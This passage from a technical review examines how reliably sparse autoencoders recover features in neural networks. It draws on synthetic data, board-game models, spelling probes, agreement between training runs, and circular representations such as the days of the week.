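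The method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma, the average hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single correct L0, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some of Gemma's latents and too low for others.

### Latents that match but never fire

A latent can point in the right direction and still not fire when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* studied a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The study matched each of the 22 to the closest of an SAE's 128 latents, then presented the feature on its own 500 times. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 latents never fired, so ablating them had no effect. The paper's figure of 77% for causally inert features comes from this result.

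The 77% overstates the problem, because it includes latents that were only the closest available match for a feature. The study reports a cosine above 0.90, its threshold for recovery, for only one of the 17. In a second run with stricter control over randomness, 18 features in the poor SAE passed the threshold, and the latents for three of them (17%) never fired. In a good SAE, all 22 features passed, and two latents (9%) never fired for the features they matched.

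The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. A cosine that ignores signs counts that latent as a match for both features, but the latent's value can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. MCC also ignores signs and would miss this problem, so it is useful that SynthSAEBench reports F1 as well. The study used only one toy network, one training run per SAE and features presented one at a time, so its percentages are weak evidence about larger models.

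### Does failure on synthetic data matter?

Researchers build synthetic activations as sparse sums of fixed directions. A language model's activations may not have that structure, so an SAE that recovers every synthetic feature could still fail on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features may not be straight directions and that nobody knows how many features, or how much correlation and hierarchy, a realistic benchmark should have. They may also have left out "unknown unknowns."

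They reply that the benchmark is a best case for SAEs because the SAEs' main assumption holds there, so there is little reason to expect a design that fails on it to succeed on a language model. They conclude that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis that features are directions.

This reply is only partly convincing. Synthetic data is a best case in one respect, since its features really are directions, but it may be harder than real data in others. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned arrangements of features that limit interference, while random directions have no such arrangement unless the researcher adds one. A failure on synthetic data shows that SAEs have a problem, but the hypothesis about language models could also be wrong.

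The negative results are most useful as counterexamples to general claims. A single SAE that reconstructs activations well with the wrong features refutes the claim that good reconstruction proves an SAE has found the true ones, however unrealistic the data. Likewise, the finding that a correct dictionary can have a higher error than a wrong one refutes the claim that lower error always means a more accurate dictionary. Estimates of how often SAEs fail, or of which design fails least, depend much more on whether the data is realistic.

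### Models trained on formal languages and board games

Testing on networks trained on a task avoids the assumption about directions, because the network learns its own way of representing the task's variables. One such task is modeling a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Researchers can calculate the nesting depth at every position and check whether a latent tracks it. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on such models found meaningful latents, but which ones they found depended heavily on the training setup. Intervening on the latents also did not have the intended effects. A modified training objective that exploited the structure of the data produced latents with more predictable effects, but the study presents this only as a proof of concept.

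Board games have many more known variables. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two transformers, each with eight layers and 512 dimensions. One had learned to predict moves from 20 million random games of Othello, and the other from 16 million human games of chess. Both received only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes could read the position of the pieces from the models' activations.

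The team defined a yes-or-no property for each type of piece on each square, such as "there is a knight on f3". This gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

- **Coverage**: for each property, find the single latent that detects it best, and average these latents' F1 scores.
- **Board reconstruction**: use 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for a property. On 1,000 new games, predict that the property holds whenever any of its latents fires, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

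The table gives the best score that any SAE achieved.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained network's SAEs score far above the random network's, whereas the description scores that Heap and colleagues studied barely separated trained from random language models. A latent for a single move is easy to describe, but you can infer little about the board from it, because later moves can change what is on a square.

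An SAE can do well on reconstruction and badly on coverage if it splits each property among several latents. Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 100 positions, and ten latents each fire on a different ten of those positions and on no others. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. Together they identify all 100 positions, so reconstruction is perfect. The real SAEs seem to be a milder case. They capture most of the information about the board, but they usually don't have a separate latent for each piece on each square.

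That counts as failure only if the model uses these properties. Researchers have changed the Othello model's next move by editing its representation of the board, which is good evidence that it uses something close to these properties. But the models typically represent a piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's move, when the two descriptions agree. Otherwise, a latent for "my knight" would look like a poor detector of white knights.

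Results for Othello have varied widely. Another team reported in 2024 that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 between about 180 and 260. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so the choice of design can greatly affect reconstruction even at similar sparsity. Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.4% accuracy.

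Cao and colleagues also tested whether SAEs help to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activation moved from one turn to the next. The chance that this measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one was 0.68 for the original activations and 0.75 for the values of the best SAE's latents. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94 in a separate test, so the activations contained much more information about legality than the unlabelled method extracted.

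Even when researchers know the rules of a game, a model trained on it may not follow those rules internally. Cao and colleagues cite work on an Othello model trained on championship games. The model accepted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. For such a model, a dictionary whose features match the board perfectly might describe the game better than it describes the model's computation.

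### Spelling and names in language models

A few variables are also known in ordinary language models, such as a word's first letter. David Chanin and several co-authors used this variable in the 2024 study that identified absorption. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from a model's activations and looked for latents that detected the same letters. They then examined words where the probe detected the letter but the latents did not fire. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S might not fire on "short" because a latent for that particular word fires instead and includes the information about its first letter.

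Someone who read only the passages that activate the S latent would find nothing wrong, because every word that activated it would begin with S. Because we know which words begin with S, we can find the ones the latent misses. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda went further in 2024 and built a whole dictionary from known variables, as a reference for SAEs. They used indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the task of working out that Alice gave the snack to Bob. Three things vary between the sentences: the name that is the right answer, the name that appears twice, and the order in which the two names first appear. The supervised dictionary has a direction for each possible value of each variable, and approximates an activation as

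x ≈ average + u(answer) + v(repeated name) + w(order)

One way to find u(Bob), the direction for "Bob" as the answer, is to average the activations of all sentences where Bob is the answer and subtract the overall average. To change the answer from Bob to Carol, one subtracts u(Bob) from the activation and adds u(Carol).

The supervised dictionary approximated the activations well and gave good control over the model's answers. SAEs also found interpretable latents for the task, but editing them gave less control. In some cases, a variable with a slightly stronger effect on the activations hid another that mattered for the answer. In others, the SAE split a variable with only two values, such as the order of the names, into many latents that were harder to interpret.

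When an SAE fails on a language model, it is hard to tell whether the activations lack a useful sparse description or the SAE failed to find it. A supervised dictionary helps to separate these explanations. If the activations were not sums of directions for these variables, the supervised dictionary should have failed too. It worked, so a useful sparse description existed and the SAEs did not fully find it. The linear probes for board games support a similar but weaker conclusion, because the model may not use a variable that a probe can read. Both methods need researchers to name the variables in advance, whereas the main attraction of SAEs is that they might find variables nobody has thought of.

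## Agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, sizes and data

Researchers know which features a dictionary should find in board games and artificial data, but not in an ordinary language model, where they can still compare one dictionary with another. If latents are features of the model, separate training runs should find the same ones, even when the runs differ in the random seed for the SAE's starting weights, the number of latents or the text.

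Two SAEs can fail this test even if every latent in both is a real feature. Suppose a model has 100,000 features, and each SAE correctly finds a random 30,000 of them. Only about 30% of the latents in one SAE would appear in the other. Disagreement shows that neither dictionary is complete, but any particular latent may still be real.

### How to match latents

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 7,000 in another. Researchers usually compare two latents by taking the cosine between their directions, but they can also run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the latents' values. Only the correlation works for SAEs trained on different transformers, because the transformers' activation spaces have unrelated coordinates.

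Researchers then need a rule for pairing the latents. Here are invented cosines between two dictionaries of three latents each.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Suppose a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7. If we match each latent to its nearest neighbour, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, so two of the three latents count as shared. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. It pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃, and only one of these pairs reaches 0.7. A stricter rule also rejects any pair in which either latent has a second partner above the threshold, which leaves no shared latents.

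Matching latents by nearest neighbour or by one-to-one assignment makes little difference in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of latents matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%.

A cosine of 0.7 has become the conventional threshold for a match. It allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but such matches don't arise by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, the values of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90. Matched latents aren't necessarily exact copies, however. If two latents are versions of the same feature with unrelated errors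 of equal size, a cosine of 0.7 between them means that each has a cosine of only √0.7, about 0.84, with the feature itself.

Some studies report average similarity instead of the share of latents above a threshold, which makes agreement look better. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency between runs, and report an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. That average could come from 60% of latents with a cosine of 0.98 and 40% with a cosine of 0.53, and the second group would have no match. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and found that each latent's highest cosine averaged about 0.90, but only 55–65% of latents met its strict standard for recovery.

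### Different seeds

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much weaker agreement between seeds. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They matched the latents once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

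Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Some of these "orphans" had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The latent matched to it in another SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Orphans had lower description scores on average, but a researcher who trained a single SAE would miss some interpretable latents and have no way of knowing it.

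Overlap between SAEs depends heavily on their design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues measured overlap in more detail on GPT-2. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs and calculated how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

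| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The ReLU SAE is the most consistent but reconstructs activations worst. This explains part of the conflict with the earlier reports, which Paulo and Belrose note came from smaller ReLU SAEs. Longer training improves consistency only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

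Stable latents also matter more to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less than half as often. Removing the stable latents still worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, such as one for words starting with "Tro", but in only 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

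An unstable latent may still reflect something that every run finds. The directions of unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the dimensions occupied by unstable latents were much the same from run to run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them crowded into a single plane. Their SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found roughly the same plane but divided it among latents differently. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

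Some of the disagreement comes from the encoder. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a search for the best code for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this made the dictionaries 17.6% more consistent and the latent values 35.9% more consistent than the average of six SAE designs. The larger gain for latent values fits Nelson and colleagues' observation that these often differ between runs even when the directions look fairly stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) makes a smaller change, tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, and reports better agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

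### Different sizes and feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had a single base64 latent, and the next larger one had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The team could not explain the third until they noticed that its strongest examples decoded to readable text.

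This split follows a real difference in the model's predictions. The latent for digits gives little support to a digit as the next token, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Other splits are harder to judge. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, such as physics text. The model may combine a general "the" feature with a general physics feature, in which case the sparsity penalty has fused the two into one latent. Or it may represent "the" in physics text as a single feature, which would let it predict the next noun more sharply than adding two separate effects would. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right. They also found that latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the small dictionary is not simply a coarse version of the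 large one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any size of SAE gives a complete list of indivisible features. To check completeness, they added latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 Small to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and they call such latents novel. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while the nearest latents in an SAE with 768 had cosines of about 0.3. Where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel, so the smaller SAE had missed information altogether.

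The remaining latents overlapped with ones that the smaller SAE already had. Adding them made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then added the same information twice, but replacing the overlapping latents with them improved it on average. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no separate latents for "blue" and "square".

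To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the directions of another SAE's latents. It described 49,152 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

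This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain related directions, but weaker evidence that their latents are compounds. The meta-SAE reproduced only 55% of the variation in the directions. Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features could also have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. Two indivisible features could then share a component. Someone who began with the larger dictionary could also describe "blue" as a compound of the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles, the sum of those three latents has a cosine of 0.87 with "blue".

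### Two separately trained transformers

Bricken and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. They trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with different seeds, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each. They matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, since each had 4,096 candidate partners and each neuron had only 512. The SAEs also used an L1 penalty, which tends to give more consistent results than TopK.

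Latents that fire together don't always have similar effects on every token. The two Arabic latents had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23. In a more extreme case, two latents that fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but negatively correlated logit weights. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next in citations, and the rest of their logit weights looked like noise. When the team weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next, similarity in effects largely followed similarity in activations.

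The team had previously seen similar neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals in models with a different activation function. These comparisons support the idea that some features recur across models, though the examples are ones the researchers happened to notice.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries can disagree and still be finding real features. They start from a postulate. A model's representation of a text x is

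f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions of M features, called atoms, and z(x) contains the atoms' nonnegative strengths. At most K atoms are active on any text. The directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out.

Classical results show when a dictionary is unique for a given size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem lets both vary. It applies if the representations are built from M atoms, K at a time, and every set of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that describes the representations exactly with K or fewer active latents must then have more than M latents, and even a larger dictionary can't do so with fewer than K active. A dictionary with even one latent fewer than M needs at least 2K active on some texts, or 20 if K = 10.

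Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct only approximately. By the recovery theorem, a dictionary still contains the most common atoms if it has the right sparsity and a nearly optimal error. Let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary of m latents that meets these conditions recovers every atom whose frequency is at least C × T(m), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. If T(m) were 0.02 and C were 5, it would recover every atom present in at least 10% of texts. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers rarer atoms. The theorem assumes that no atom always occurs with another.

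A third theorem relaxes that requirement for parent and child features, such as "animal" and "dog". It guarantees latents that fire when the parent and each child are present, though their directions may differ from the true ones. It avoids the absorption problem by assuming that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. A single latent for "dog and animal" fixes the ratio between the two, so it can't reconstruct every example of a dog.

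From these theorems the authors derive three predictions:

- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different text should share the latents that are common in both.
- A sufficiently large SAE should contain both parents and children, so a parent that disappears through splitting should eventually return.

They tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and matched directions one-to-one with a threshold of 0.7. The table includes a check with a second seed for the Gemini model.

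| Latents | Gemini: matched with another seed | Gemini: matched in every larger SAE | Nemotron: matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The figure of about 70% for SAEs with 4,096 latents is high if one expects every latent to split. But 72.6% of 4,096 is 2,974 latents, only 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result provides very little evidence about the other 98%. The theory also doesn't predict 70% specifically. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. The paper's simulations recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

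For the second prediction, they compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five mixtures of text, and found that 26% to 59% of directions matched. Principal components matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%, but this is a weak baseline because components with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Some of the mixtures also overlapped, because one contained all the datasets. But many of the mismatches may be unrelated to the text, because SAEs of this size can differ a lot between seeds.

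The authors tested the third prediction on word prefixes, cities and biological species, where the hierarchy is known. They chose the best single latent for each category on half of the data and tested it on the other half. On average, the chosen latents performed best at every level of each hierarchy in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Good latents for some parent categories also disappeared as SAE size increased, then came back. With 512 latents, one latent for words beginning with "a" caught 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best available one caught 24%, and with 131,072 it caught 95%.

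Peng and colleagues describe the latents of small SAEs as "molecules", or mixtures of "atoms". With one latent for pets, an SAE learns a general mixture. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" and no longer has the general one. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. To illustrate this, they treat the latents of their largest SAE as the atoms, which assumes the point in dispute, that those latents are atomic. Their approach reverses that of Leask and colleagues, who broke large dictionaries down into latents like those of small ones.

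### How far the two sides conflict

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. At 32,768 latents, Paulo and Belrose found 42% agreement between seeds, and Peng and colleagues found 54.5%. Both found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. The higher figures come mostly from smaller dictionaries, and the lowest comes from a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

Frequency explains part of this. Larger dictionaries contain more rare latents, and rare latents are less likely to recur. When a latent that persisted was paired at random with one that did not, the persistent latent fired more often in 80–92% of pairs for Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Lim and colleagues got only 61% from a similar test between seeds on Pythia-70M, after excluding latents that hardly ever fired. They got 82% using how close a latent's direction was to its nearest neighbours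 in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more reproducible, contrary to what they had expected.

The effect of sparsity is harder to interpret. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, 64% of latents were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were dead, but only 16% of the live ones were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found less agreement at higher k. Yet when Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in their smaller SAEs, the "a" latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 produces mixtures. Choosing k to maximise agreement might therefore make the latents worse.

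Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, not just the directions. They found the two closely related, so this probably explains little of the gap. The kind of model could matter more. An embedding model has one vector for a whole text, and many of the latents that Peng and colleagues found are topics such as cheese or jazz. Paulo and Belrose studied activations for single tokens, where an SAE also has to represent punctuation and fragments of words. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. Until someone runs it, their evidence is limited to embeddings and only suggests what might be true of the activations that most SAE research studies.

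### Whether agreement shows that a latent is real

Two runs can agree because they started from the same weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines an SAE design known for its stability and points out that the runs began with identical dictionaries, so their final agreement doesn't show that training from different starting points produces similar dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers could match latents so well between its layers. The seed studies by Lim, Gerasimov, Paulo and their colleagues used different starting weights but kept the training data in the same order, which probably raises agreement somewhat.

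Even independent runs share a training objective, so they can all learn the same mixture of "dog" and "animal". Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs was a reliable guide to recovery of the true features on their artificial data, but that doesn't rule out a bias that affects all runs on a real model. In the ReLU SAEs, the L1 penalty that makes runs consistent also rewards such mixtures, so high agreement alone is not reassuring.

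Comparing dictionaries from two transformers rules out features peculiar to one network, but not features that reflect peculiarities of the text. The "pone" latents appeared in both of Bricken and colleagues' transformers because scientific citations are so common in the training data. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 latents with closely correlated values in the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, but both SAEs were trained on the same collection of texts.

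Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence that agreement reflects more than the text and the method. When they repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. Agreement between seeds can therefore detect something that training adds to the network, which description scores often fail to do. It still can't establish that the network uses each stable latent as a unit. For example, SAEs with different seeds could all find the "giraffe" latent of the animal-drawing network, so it could pass this test too.

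## Comparison with neurons and with decompositions that assume other shapes

If all SAEs share a wrong assumption, they can agree and still misdescribe the network. An SAE represents an activation as a sum of separate directions, with few active at once and, in most designs, no negative coefficients. If the model stores something in another form, the SAE still returns latents that may look sensible. Researchers have looked for structure that this format leaves out, and have compared latents with the model's own neurons, which don't depend on dictionary learning.

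### A circle cut into seven latents

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one. Monday is at (1, 0), and each later day is another 51.4 degrees around the circle, so Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). A later layer could compute "two days after" by rotating the point 103 degrees.

An SAE with non-negative values could describe the circle with four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, or with seven, one for each day. Both dictionaries reconstruct every day perfectly.

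| | Four latents along the axes | Seven latents, one per day |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost of Monday | 1 | 1 |
| L1 cost of Tuesday | 1.41 | 1 |
| L1 cost of Wednesday | 1.20 | 1 |
| Average L1 cost over the week | 1.27 | 1 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.86 | 1 |

The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven latents. Each fires on only one day, so its description would have perfect precision and sensitivity, and a rater would have no reason to suspect that the seven belong together. The only clue is the angle between their directions, which has a cosine of 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days on opposite sides of the circle.

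A smaller dictionary might have four latents, for Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, Friday, and the weekend. With one active at a time, these reproduce 84% of the variance. The "weekend" latent looks like a concept in its own right, and in a larger dictionary it would split into Saturday and Sunday, even though the circle contains no hierarchy. If the model also used the points between the days, larger dictionaries would keep splitting the circle beyond seven latents. With N evenly spaced latents and one active, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/N), which is 0.19 for 7 latents, 0.05 for 14 and 0.01 for 28.

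### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of when several dimensions form a single feature. A feature is reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent parts. Breeds of dog, with one direction per breed, are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

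Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the team also measures how close a feature comes to splitting. One measure is the largest share of points that have nearly the same value along a single direction. For seven equally common breeds, six of the seven have the value zero along the "poodle" direction, so the share is 86%. For the seven days on a circle, no line passes through more than two points, so at most two days have the same value along any direction, a share of 29%.

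To find such features, Engels and colleagues start with an ordinary SAE and link every pair of latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold. They treat each connected group as a cluster. In the weekday example, a threshold of 0.5 links each day to its two neighbours, which puts all seven in one cluster. They then rebuild the activations from each cluster alone and look at the shape of the result. This produced circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The SAEs had captured these circles, but no single latent showed one.

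Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on tasks that require adding days or months. They conclude that these models use the circle as a unit to compute the answer. If so, a "Monday" latent is only part of the feature, even though its description is accurate and its effect is real.

### A ring or seven spokes

Researchers usually draw the circle by fitting a smooth curve, or manifold, through seven average activations, one for each day. This doesn't show whether the model uses the parts of the curve between the days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation of a weekday token around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on the output. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Earlier work had found that natural activations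 tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so this suggests seven separate states.

They then looked for activations that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", the time of day shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure. An equally large change outside the plane of the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the predicted hour by one to two hours. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation mostly moved from one day's position towards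 the centre of the ring, not towards the neighbouring day.

For the early layers, a dictionary with seven latents may therefore be a better description than a continuous ring. A latent's value can reflect the model's uncertainty by being lower when the day is ambiguous. But seven unconnected latents leave out the order of the days. The continuous description may hold closer to the output, since steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. Gupta and colleagues note that Wurgaft and colleagues, whose 2026 work found smooth changes in behaviour, had steered at a late layer.

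The shape alone doesn't show what the model computes. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that statistical regularities in text can produce such shapes, and that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations.

### Why each design favours one geometry

An encoder's rule for when a latent fires limits the shapes that the latent can pick out. A ReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. A TopK latent without a bias fires when it is among the k best matches, which depends on the activation's direction from the offset but not its distance.

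On the weekday circle, ReLU and TopK SAEs can give different results for the same activation. A ReLU latent for Monday must output 0 on Tuesday, whose activation has a component of 0.62 along Monday's direction. Taking the dot product of the activation with 2.66 times that direction and adding a bias of −1.66 gives 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. Suppose the model's confidence is low and the activation is only half as long, at (0.5, 0). The Monday latent then computes 2.66 × 0.5 − 1.66 = −0.33, so it outputs 0, as do the latents for the other days. A TopK SAE with k = 1 returns Monday with a value of 0.5.

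Neither design could give a latent to a concept that occurs only at half length. Any ReLU latent that fires at (0.5, 0) but not at the centre of the circle must also fire on at least one of the full-length days, and the TopK latent doesn't distinguish half length from full length. Other designs are biased toward other structures, as Matryoshka SAEs are toward hierarchies.

A block-sparse dictionary makes groups of latents the unit of sparsity. It approximates an activation as

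x ≈ b + Σ_g D_g z_g, with penalty λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖

D_g contains the directions in group g, and z_g contains their values, which may be negative. One group of two directions can represent the weekday circle with a sparsity penalty of 1 for each day, the same as seven separate latents, and it keeps the days in order. This format matches the hypothesis of Engels and colleagues that activations are sparse sums of low-dimensional features. Gupta and colleagues also cite work from 2026 that treats whole manifolds as the features to discover.

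Block sparsity is also biased toward grouping features that merely occur together. When two unrelated features at right angles, such as "French" and "recipe", are both active with strength 1, the penalty is 2 if they are in separate blocks but only √2 if they share one. Finding two directions in one block therefore doesn't show that they form one feature.

Dense latents are active on a large share of tokens, so they fit poorly with the assumption that features are sparse. In Gemma 2 they often come in opposite pairs, so a rater would see two latents where the model may have a single variable. Dense variables also take up some of the k latents that a TopK SAE can activate on each token. If ten of them are nearly always present and k is 32, only 22 latents remain for everything else. If two dense variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, any rotation of their axes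 gives two variables that are just as independent and just as dense. Sparsity therefore can't identify the right axes, even if an SAE finds the right plane.

All these formats assume that a direction has one meaning, which gets stronger as the vector gets longer. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that steer towards two different tasks when added separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. A description that fits a latent at one activation value may therefore not fit it at another.

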